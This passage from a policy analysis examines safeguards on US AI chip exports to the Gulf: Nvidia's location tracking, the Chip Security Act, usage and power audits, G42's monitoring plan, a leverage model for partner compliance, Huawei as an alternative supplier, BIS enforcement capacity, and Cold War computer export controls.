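The largest real deployment is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tool combines server data with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

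On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers" (cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number in the example cluster. Customers use it to prove to BIS auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

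The figure of 100,000 shows that the tool can run on a large scale, but not how well it works, since Nvidia gave no error rates and did not mention any missing chips that the tool had found. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia also gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. Nvidia reportedly supports the signed identity reports behind the tool only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. The GB300s in the Gulf are Blackwell chips, so they should qualify. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the delay method on H100s, so older chips may be capable of something similar.

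Nvidia's requirement may also not cover many of the chips in the Gulf. It does not apply to Microsoft, Oracle or the other American companies that are due to receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips. Core42 and Humain both rent out computing power, so they probably count as neoclouds, but Nvidia hasn't named them. If G42 became a US company to keep its BIS approval, it might no longer count as a "non-US" provider. A compute deal should therefore require location checks at the site, whoever owns the chips.

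### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

As drafted, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to track the location of advanced chips through site inspections, company attestations or signal delay, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, because an attestation may be little more than a signed promise.

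By December 9, 2026, the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days. If it becomes law, the act could matter more in the UAE than in most countries. G42's new chips need no licence, so BIS can no longer attach security conditions to them, but a duty in the act would apply even without a licence.

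Nvidia, which had commercial reasons to worry about such measures, has publicly opposed them with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator questioned the company at the end of July 2025 over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. A buyer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi might ask the same questions.

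The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the wording it quotes, which says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. The wording still answers the fear that Congress would force Nvidia to build one. A tool can report a chip's location without being able to turn the chip off. It does add software that an attacker might exploit, so Nvidia's concern about security is reasonable, but that concern supports outside testing more than it supports having no checks.

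The other objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to maintain now that Nvidia plans to require its customers to use Fleet Intelligence.

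### What records of use can show

Even perfect location checks would not have caught the Chinese company that rented 350 chips in the earlier example. To find it, the operator or an auditor has to look at how customers use the chips. Four kinds of record can help:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | What it reveals about lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Which account used which chips, and for how long | Who is behind the account, or any use the operator left out | The size and timing of their projects |
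| Power records | How hard the racks are working | Who is using them, or for what | Little for a whole site; busy periods if the meter covers one customer's racks |
| Network records | How much data moves, when, and between which addresses | The content of encrypted traffic, or where a user really is | Whom they exchange data with |
| Signed hardware reports | That a genuine chip is running approved software | Who the tenant is, or usually what it is training | Little beyond their software and settings |

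Usage logs are the most useful because they connect chips to accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor checks how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Regulators do not yet use them for export controls.

An auditor can start by checking that the hours add up. The example cluster has 35,000 chips and a year has 8,760 hours, so rentals, the owner's use, repairs and idle time should total about 307 million chip-hours. A 1% error would be about 3 million chip-hours, enough to hide four 90-day rentals of 350 chips each, or three training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A 1% tolerance is therefore too loose here, though it may be fine in ordinary accounting.

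Power records can be used to check the logs. The racks draw about 58 MW at full load. Suppose half of them are logged as idle and an idle rack uses a third of its full power. The racks should draw about 39 MW, and a reading of 58 MW would mean the operator was hiding a lot of work. But five secretly busy racks would add only 0.4 MW, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. Meters on individual racks would detect this, as long as someone other than the operator collected the readings.

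Network and power records together can also help distinguish training from running a chatbot. Training has a steady load and heavy traffic between chips, while a chatbot has busy and quiet hours. Neither pattern is proof, because a university's climate simulation can look much like training, and a company that generates text in bulk may keep its chips busy all night. An unusual pattern justifies asking the tenant questions, but not automatically closing its account.

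Signed hardware reports are harder to forge than an operator's log, at least without physically attacking the chip, but they confirm only the chip's identity and the software it started with. If the approved software is a general-purpose system that lets tenants run whatever they like, the report won't show whether the tenant is a bank or a weapons laboratory. The operator could approve only software that records the type and size of each job, but tenants would lose some flexibility and privacy.

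Privacy matters to lawful customers as well. A competitor with access to usage logs could tell when an AI company had started a large training run, and network records could show which hospitals send data to M42, G42's healthcare company. The Emirati armed forces, who are also approved users of the chips, are unlikely to want American officials watching their workloads. Confidential computing would hide lawful customers' work from the operator, but it would also hide the work of a tenant that had lied about its purpose.

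A sensible compromise is for the operator to give American officials monthly totals for the whole site and name only tenants that pass the threshold of 200,000 chip-hours a year suggested earlier. Most banks and hospitals would stay anonymous, while the 350-chip tenant would be named within 24 days. The contract should also forbid officials from passing the data to commercial rivals.

### G42's monitoring framework

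G42 announced a plan of this kind in February 2026, called the Assurance Compute Framework. It has three main parts:

- A "common operating picture" would give a continuous view of where the American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.
- Cryptographic tracking would record how customers use the computing power, with what G42 calls "secure token-level tracking".
- End-user verification would check who is using the clusters, as Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, described it to Congress.

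"Token-level" is ambiguous. AI developers use "token" for the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If G42 means this, the system could measure how much people use the models installed on its machines, but it would reveal much less about a tenant that rents bare chips to train its own model. "Token" can also mean a digital credential, which G42 could attach to every job, including training. That would be considerably more useful, because American officials worry most about training.

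The framework seems broader than Fleet Intelligence, because it is supposed to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are. Combs reports that Helberg told Congress the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency". That claim is too strong for a system G42 had only just announced. According to TNW, Helberg also called the framework "unprecedented" and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains.

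It is not clear who would see the data. Helberg spoke of American policymakers, and the UAE Embassy has promised real-time information to American partners. G42 itself promises only "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities". That could mean a live feed to BIS, or a meeting every six months at which G42 presents its own summary. A live feed would be much better, because BIS could compare the data with Nvidia's location records before G42 could edit it.

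The framework is also voluntary. Helberg described it as a pilot "on a voluntary basis", and the July 2026 rule does not require it. If BIS renews its approval in April 2027, G42 could then cut back the monitoring without breaking any published American rule. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* recommends making chip tracking a formal part of the rules between the two countries. BIS could also make the monitoring a condition of renewal.

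Nobody appears to have published results. G42's announcement is almost entirely about what it "intends" to do, and the embassy still describes the system as a pilot. Outsiders don't know how many chips it covers, how many alerts it has raised or whether it has ever caught an unauthorised user.

BIS could learn a lot from a fairly cheap test. An American agency could set up a plausible front company and rent 350 chips for a month, with the consent of G42's management but without telling the staff who monitor the system. It would then see whether anyone noticed, how long that took, and whether the alert reached Washington.

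## Keeping leverage after delivery, and comparing the deal with refusal

Most of the safeguards in a compute deal depend on the partner having something to lose. Before delivery, G42 has to satisfy Washington to get its chips. Once 35,000 of them are running in Abu Dhabi, an American official can object to a blocked inspection but can't easily take the hardware back. *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, calls the administration's approach "almost impossible to reverse" because adversaries can target the technology more easily once it is abroad.

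The supplier keeps some leverage after delivery, because the partner will want more chips, newer ones and help running them. The strength of that leverage depends on what else the partner could buy and whether it expects Washington to act.

### When a partner has reason to comply

A simple model with four quantities shows how these things combine:

- p is the chance that the supplier's side detects a breach and punishes it by ending supply.
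- F is the value to the partner of future American supply.
- A is the value of the best alternative supplier.
- G is the partner's gain from the breach.

A partner that complies gets F. A partner that cheats gets G at once, then keeps F with probability 1 − p or falls back on A with probability p. Complying is the better choice if

F > G + (1 − p) × F + p × A

which simplifies to

p × (F − A) > G

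The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for G42 or Humain.

| Case | p | F | A | G | p × (F − A) | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Better alternative supplier | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Punishment less likely | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| More valuable breach | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| Better alternative, but punishment more likely | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |

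The chance p is the probability that inspectors detect a breach multiplied by the probability that Washington punishes a breach once it is detected. If inspectors would detect 60% of breaches and Washington would punish half of those, p is 0.3. Perfect monitoring would raise p only to 0.5, and if Washington never punished anyone, p would be zero even with perfect monitoring.

An unreliable supplier also loses leverage, even over an honest partner, because the partner has to believe that it will get F if it behaves. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that American supply will stop anyway, because of a change of president or a licensing backlog. With the starting values, future supply is then worth 9.2 instead of 10 (four-fifths of 10 plus one-fifth of 6), and p × (F − A) drops to 0.96, which is just too low.

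The model's biggest weakness is that it treats the partner as a single decision-maker. If a G42 manager took a bribe to admit a Chinese tenant, the company would lose future deliveries but the manager would keep the money. The threat of losing deliveries may persuade Sheikh Tahnoon to watch his managers more closely, but it doesn't deter the manager directly.

### What the supplier can still withhold

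Future shipments are the most obvious thing to withhold. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. The November 2025 approvals covered 35,000 for each, so both companies still needed approval for most of the chips they wanted. Humain's latest order also comes in phases. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that the first of about 27,000 chips are due this quarter, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Humain still needs licences, so BIS could inspect the first phase before allowing the next.

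Dividing a fixed order into batches deters cheating less as fewer batches remain. Suppose the 35,000 chips arrive in seven batches of 5,000, and F starts at 10 and consists entirely of the batches still to come. The alternative, A, is always worth 60% of what remains, and p and G stay at 0.3 and 1. After one batch, p × (F − A) is 1.03, barely enough to deter cheating. After two it is 0.86, so the partner would gain more by cheating even with five batches outstanding. In reality G would probably rise as well, since a partner with more chips has more to misuse.

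The supplier therefore needs to control something the partner will still want after the current order, and new generations of chips can serve that purpose. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell chips such as the GB300. If that is right, 37 MW of Rubin chips could do the work of all 200 MW in the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Another generation, Feynman, should follow in 2028. A partner that lost access to newer chips would still have working ones but would fall behind its competitors.

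BIS has given up much of its control over the timing of chip deliveries to the UAE, because under the July 2026 rule G42 can order chips without a licence until April 2027. Nvidia could write staged deliveries into its own contract, but it gets paid sooner if it delivers everything at once.

Withholding spare parts works slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77% would still be running after five years. Withholding parts for the liquid cooling might have an effect sooner, because one failed pump could stop many chips. Ending software support would leave the partner without security fixes or support for new kinds of model, but the installed software would keep running. These measures make a breach less attractive over time but would not stop a Chinese tenant from finishing a 90-day training run.

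A cloud cut-off is much faster. Where an American company holds the administrator accounts, it can lock G42 out within minutes, and a developer can withdraw its models. But losing American models would matter less if G42 could switch to Chinese models with published weights, which The Week describes as powerful and affordable. Those models would run on chips G42 already had. A broad cut-off would also disrupt banks and hospitals that had done nothing wrong, so an American operator should be able to suspend one customer or one cluster at a time.

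The UAE's promised investment in American data centres gives Washington assets that it could freeze, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommends insisting on such matching investment. The Commerce Department valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

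However, Commerce cited that investment as a reason to loosen controls on the UAE. An administration that values the money so highly would probably not freeze it over five missing racks. The investment may well make American officials more reluctant to punish the UAE, which would lower p.

A deposit would be more useful because it could be small enough to seize. The partner would pay it into an account outside the Gulf and lose it, along with future supply, after a proven breach. If D is the deposit, the condition becomes p × (F − A + D) > G. When A is 8, a deposit of 2 would raise the left side from 0.6 to 1.2 and give the partner a reason to comply again.

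### How much a breach would be worth

The gain from an ordinary commercial breach may be quite small, because G42 could rent the chips to a lawful tenant instead. In the earlier example of a Chinese company that wants 350 chips, if a lawful tenant would pay $28 million for them and the Chinese company offered 20% more, G42 would gain only $5.6 million by choosing the Chinese company.

Future supply is worth far more. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for the AI chip in a GB300 system, G42's planned 100,000 chips a year would cost $20 billion over five years. Suppose G42 would earn 10% more from the chips than they cost, a gain of $2 billion, and its best alternative would bring 60% of that gain. F − A is then $800 million, and a 0.7% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the small rental.

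Renting the whole 35,000-chip cluster to Chinese customers at the same premium would bring in an extra $560 million, and G42 would turn that down only if it expected at least a 70% chance of punishment. A rental that large would also be much harder to hide. These figures depend heavily on the assumed profit, but they suggest that Washington has more reason to worry about large, deliberate breaches and dishonest employees than about G42 risking its supply for one small tenant.

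Legal sales to China may reduce the gain further. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of such approvals in November. A Chinese company that can buy American chips at home has less reason to pay extra in Abu Dhabi. But Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that the GB300 remained off-limits to China as of July, so access to it still had some value.

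Money is also the wrong measure for a breach that the Emirati state itself chose. The state might trade access to chips for Chinese weapons or diplomatic help, and no outsider could reliably estimate what that was worth in money.

### Whether Huawei could replace American chips

Supporters argue that refusing the deals would send Gulf buyers to Huawei. In mid-2025, Trump officials who wanted the Gulf projects approved cited Huawei's attempts to export chips as another reason to hurry, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

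Huawei approached the region, but its offer was small. DealStreetAsia's *Huawei seeks AI chip deals in Middle East, Southeast Asia* reports that Huawei offered its older Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands, to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, along with remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Huawei chips. It had completed no deals. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, adds that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi showed little interest, while Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority appeared more receptive.

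Limited production is the main obstacle to a bigger offer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output, which equals about 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled supplies. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

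Huawei's output this year would not cover the 500,000 chips a year planned for the UAE, even if Chinese companies got none of it. If a GB300 counts as three to five H100s, the UAE's chips would equal 1.5 to 2.5 million H100s, or 1.7 to 2.8 times that output. Beijing could match the 35,000 chips approved for G42 if it cared enough about winning over the UAE, since that would take 12% to 20% of Huawei's output. The "low thousands" of chips offered in 2025, read generously as 3,000, would equal at most about 590 GB300s, even if they were as good as Huawei's average chip today.

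Officials have also disagreed about how good Huawei's chips are. A letter to Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as capable as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) instead finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projects a seventeenfold gap by 2027.

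These claims are compatible. CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack and fills 16 racks instead of one. A Gulf buyer with cheap energy and plenty of land could accept that more easily than most buyers, so each chip's quality matters less to it than whether Huawei can make enough chips.

Huawei is a better alternative for modest uses than for training frontier models. By Epoch AI's figures, its coming Ascend 950DT costs perhaps $20,000 and may match Nvidia's chip in memory speed per dollar, which matters when running finished models for many tasks. Just Security notes that most new Gulf AI deals apply existing technology. They include G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander and Saudi Aramco's industrial projects with IBM. For customers like these, A could be close to F.

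Malaysia's decision may soon show how willing governments are to buy Chinese AI chips. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but had signed nothing. No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, so Gulf governments evidently had not either. Washington has also warned that using the 910C anywhere could violate American export rules. This makes Huawei a less valuable alternative for Gulf buyers, who could put their American supply at risk by choosing it.

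On this evidence, refusal would not simply hand the Gulf's large AI projects to Huawei in 2026, and probably would not in 2028. That outcome is more plausible for smaller government and business systems, where Chinese companies already have customers. Lawfare notes that TAMM, a UAE government service platform, relies on Tencent Cloud, and that Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

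### What each side needs to be true

Supporters claim that refusal would lose the United States a market to Huawei, and that the threat of a cut-off would enforce the deal's safeguards. These claims are in tension. If Huawei is a strong alternative, A is high and refusal would lose the market, but the partner also has little to fear from losing American supply, so the safeguards are weak. If A is low, the threat works well, but Washington can also refuse or demand stricter terms without losing much to Huawei.

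Supporters can partly answer this by arguing that A falls over time as G42 comes to depend on American systems. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) suggests that American sales may also deny China the scale it needs to compete. The Middle East Institute argues that agreed standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology.

This is a reasonable argument for sales that make it harder for the buyer to switch suppliers. It supports Lawfare's proposal to make continued chip access conditional on Gulf governments replacing Chinese cloud services and restricting investment in Chinese AI companies. Aramco's venture-capital arm, for example, joined a $400 million investment round for the Chinese start-up Zhipu in 2024. The argument doesn't support selling without such conditions, because a partner that keeps its Chinese suppliers can still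 switch to them.

Gulf states may depend on the United States for more than chips. Semafor quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for these states, which hope that Washington will protect a region where American technology companies have so much at stake. If they are right, a breach would put American protection at risk as well as future chips, and F would be much larger. Semafor calls the idea untested. Qatar and Saudi Arabia obtained American security commitments in 2025, but arguably through ordinary diplomacy rather than investment pledges. Iran has since attacked data centres in the Gulf, so hosting American data centres does not keep a country out of a war.

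If China can't supply the Gulf at scale, the United States keeps some leverage after delivering 35,000 chips, because G42 still needs American companies for the next 100,000. This also weakens the case made by critics such as Just Security, which argues that the administration has "handed away" control over computing power, which may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets. The critics' argument is stronger against a promise of future supply without conditions, because a partner that expects the next chips whatever it does has no reason to fear losing them.

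The Gulf states are also looking for alternatives outside the United States and China. According to Just Security, MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing firm Pasqal. A European data centre would protect a Gulf investor from a ban on shipments to Abu Dhabi, but not from a ban that also covered its projects abroad.

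### Selling less instead of refusing

The AI Diffusion Rule offered an alternative to both the deals and refusal, since it would have let Gulf states buy limited quantities of chips. According to CFR, the rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom had few restrictions, while China, Russia and Iran faced very strict ones. About 150 countries fell in between, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Switzerland.

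Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could import chips equal to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double that limit. A company with special approval could have up to 320,000 for itself. Approved American cloud companies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

| Limit or plan for the UAE | H100 equivalents |
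|---|---|
| Basic cap, through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Cap with a government agreement, through 2027 | 100,000 |
| Cap for one specially approved company, through 2027 | 320,000 |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 105,000–175,000 |
| G42's planned share, per year | 300,000–500,000 |
| Planned total for the UAE, per year | 1.5–2.5 million |

Senate Banking Democrats say the end of the rule lets the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as it could have before. That seems a fairer comparison than measuring a year of planned shipments against the basic cap, which gives a ratio of 30 to 50. The higher ratio exaggerates the difference because American companies are due to receive four-fifths of the chips and could have used their own allowance under the rule. G42 could also have applied for special approval, although it might not have received it.

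A cap limits how much computing power can be lost, but it doesn't prevent a loss. Even the basic cap would have allowed 10,000 to 17,000 GB300s. Anyone who diverted all of them for 90 days could do two to three times the computation used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A cap also leaves the buyer wanting more chips when it reaches the limit, so Washington has something to offer in return for good conduct.

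According to CFR, AI developers and cloud companies objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and encourage middle-tier countries to buy from Chinese suppliers. They also saw Gulf money as the best way to expand the American industry. The objection about innovation has some force, because caps for 150 countries would have meant a lot of paperwork and some lost sales. The objection about Chinese suppliers looks weak at the scale of the planned deals, since Huawei could not have filled the gap. It is a better argument against very tight caps on small buyers.

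Refusing some Gulf orders also hurts the United States less when chips are scarce, because the manufacturer can sell the chips elsewhere. According to Il Foglio, Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, said after the July rule that supplying the UAE worsens the shortage and slows American AI development. He also called the UAE "a back door for China". The chip manufacturer TSMC had recently warned that the shortage had no immediate solution.

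The war has weakened the commercial case too. Just Security had estimated that connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, against about two years in the United States. It now assumes a six-month delay, construction costs 10% higher, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE probably earns a lower return than one in the United States. The Gulf still has cheap energy and ready capital, so some projects there may be worth building, but American companies would now give up less by moving others to the United States.

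For G42's own chips, a capped or staged deal therefore looks better than either refusing to sell or selling without limits. It would keep G42 as a customer while Huawei can't match the supply, and leave Washington with future shipments it could withhold. The case for refusal is stronger for the newest closed model weights, because threatening to withhold future supply can't undo a theft.

### Whether BIS has the staff to act

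This leverage depends on officials in Washington using it, and BIS has few people for the work. Its head told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and that its resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, which would slightly more than double the unit, but said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". A GAO review found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but the largest recent increases went mainly to controls on Russia and a new office for technology supply chains.

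BIS has also had trouble keeping its staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports turnover of nearly 20% and a drop of about 25% in licences processed. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler in July to ask about licensing delays. She opposes the administration, but industry has complained about the delays too. A slow agency weakens leverage because it misses breaches and makes honest partners doubt that their next shipment will arrive.

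The agency's enforcement looks stronger when measured by fines, which Kessler said rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Recent cases include a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty for Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million in penalties in a case involving Bosch. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending bills could raise fines further, although government training for exporters has slowed.

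These cases show that BIS will punish large companies that do business in the United States, but not that it would cut off a foreign partner backed by a friendly government. The fines are also small compared with the trade at stake. At $40,000 each, G42's planned 100,000 chips a year would be worth $4 billion, more than 12 times all the fines BIS imposed in 2025.

Former officials give a much worse account of the chip-smuggling cases. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that investigators had gone to the FBI because Lutnick and others were interfering. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside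 Commerce." A month earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had reported similar allegations from former employees.

These are allegations by people who left the department, and some may have grievances. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17. Kessler can cite the indictment in the Supermicro case, which BIS agents helped to obtain. Both accounts could be true if BIS finished older or simpler cases while officials held up sensitive ones. A Gulf partner would care most about the sensitive cases, since any case against it would be among them.

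In May, BIS was also lenient about chips that Chinese companies' overseas offices already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats this as evidence that enforcement had failed. A partner could conclude that a breach is less risky once the chips are running.

### Whether Washington would want to punish the UAE

Commercial interests discourage punishment. The Center on Global Energy Policy explains that the Trump administration believes export controls reduce American companies' revenue and market share. An official who stopped shipments to the UAE would hurt the companies the deals were meant to help. The chip shortage makes this less of a problem for now, because Nvidia could sell the withheld chips to another customer, but American companies with expensive data centres in Abu Dhabi have no similar alternative.

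The war with Iran makes punishment even harder. Commerce credited the UAE with "a key role" in the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, according to Freifeld, and noted that the country is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. A president who needed Emirati help would find it very hard to cut off G42, the country's leading AI company, even if it failed to check its tenants.

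Washington still uses controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule on remote access also added licence requirements for five more countries. But it is easier to make a rule for many countries than to punish one important partner.

There is also an alleged conflict of interest. According to Senate Banking Democrats, who rely largely on press reports, Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. MGX later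 used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the US attorney in Delaware to take note of the investment. In his letter, he argues that the investment may fall under the Constitution's ban on payments from foreign states to US officials (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Warren called the July rule "corrupt". The White House and World Liberty deny any connection between the investment and chip policy.

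The order of events is suspicious but does not prove that the investment changed policy. Humain received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, and the Democrats' documents describe no Saudi stake in World Liberty. The investment is therefore a less likely explanation for the November 2025 approvals. The July rule favoured the UAE alone, which fits the allegation better, but the UAE's role in the war could also explain it.

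A conflict of interest matters for the safeguards even if no official acted improperly. Emirati leaders might believe that the investment protects G42, and that belief alone would lower p. An official who discovered a breach would also have to recommend action against a business partner of the president's family, and might look for a quieter solution.

The UAE's new status may also be vulnerable if Washington's leadership changes, Just Security warns. That risk would give the United States leverage over G42 only if the next administration based its decision about supply on G42's conduct. If G42 expected to lose its supply however it behaved, it would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible now and little reason to behave well later.

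A supplier can rely less on political will by making some consequences of a breach automatic. For example, the contract could suspend the next delivery as soon as an outside auditor found more than 35 chips unaccounted for, and release it once the partner accounted for them. It could treat a refused inspection the same way. An official who wanted to lift the suspension early would have to send a signed explanation to the relevant congressional committees. The administration could still let a breach go unpunished, but it would have to do so openly, and G42 could not assume that it would.

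## What happened when computers were exported under supervision before

The United States has been selling powerful computers under supervision to rivals and to partners it doesn't fully trust since the 1970s. Auditors later reviewed many of the records, which show how carefully the US government checks on a computer after delivery, when it has less left to withhold from the buyer.

### Control Data machines in the Soviet Union

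In 1972 the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, installed a CDC-6200, a scientific computer from the American company Control Data. According to JINR, the institute later upgraded it to a two-processor CDC-6500 and added remote terminals in 1976. A description of the original machine would therefore have been out of date for an inspector visiting in 1977.

President Nixon set standard terms for such sales two years after the Dubna machine arrived, in National Security Decision Memorandum 247. The text is in CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), a file of government papers. Communist countries could buy fairly powerful computers through a simplified procedure on these conditions:

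- The buyer promised in writing to use the computer peacefully and to report any significant change.
- The seller's staff had free access to the computer and to information about its use.
- They visited monthly, or quarterly for weaker machines, to check that the computer had not moved and was still doing the approved work.
- The seller reported the results to the government that issued the licence.

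In April 1976 the United States and its allies began a similar safeguard programme through COCOM, the committee that coordinated their export controls. The inspectors worked for a company that hoped to sell the buyer more computers, so they had the same conflict of interest Nvidia has when it checks its own customers.

In a July 1975 report on a proposed IBM installation, since released by the CIA, Pentagon staff concluded that the Soviet users could secretly divert much of the system's capacity. No feasible change to the processors, they found, would restrict the machines to their stated purpose. However, they thought that supplying fewer disk drives would limit how many the buyer could divert.

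The Carter administration refused to license the export of a $13 million Control Data Cyber 76 computer. According to Time, Pentagon scientists were alarmed partly because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency relied on an earlier model, the Cyber 74.

In October 1976 the White House also approved the sale of a Control Data computer system to China, while admitting that the terms did not meet its own safeguard requirements. The secretary of state had concluded that the sale served American foreign policy, and the secretary of defence thought special conditions made it safe enough. The White House stated in the approval memo that the exception set no precedent, but the case shows that foreign policy goals can override written standards.

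### Who read the reports

GAO audited the safeguard programme in 1979. Commerce's database listed 107 open agreements, though the official in charge of it thought some were missing. At one report a quarter, 107 agreements would produce 428 reports a year. The licensing officer who reviewed the reports said he scanned them for anything wrong and had found nothing so far. He did not know whether all the required ones had arrived.

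GAO asked to see the reports on three sales:

- Commerce had authorised the first sale in early 1977 and required monthly reports, but had none on file in April 1978. When the officer contacted the seller, it sent one and asked whether reports were due quarterly or yearly.
- For the second, the reports were supposed to go to an allied government, because the main component came from that country.
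- The third seller had sent three quarterly reports together in March 1978. The oldest was for December 1976, and the two most recent were missing.

Neither of the two sellers that owed Commerce reports had sent them on time, but three files are too few to estimate how common late reporting was.

American officials could also inspect equipment themselves. Between April 1977 and January 1978 they began only five such checks abroad across all strategic goods, not just computers. Four left them with doubts, including one in which the equipment was missing and had probably gone to a Communist country. Officials usually asked for a check when they already suspected something, so four in five is not a typical failure rate.

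Usage records did not help much either. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes a large computer at the Soviet Kama River truck factory. The American supplier monitored the computer and sent the Commerce Department thick printouts showing how the factory allocated computing time. OTA believed that Commerce spot-checked the printouts at most.

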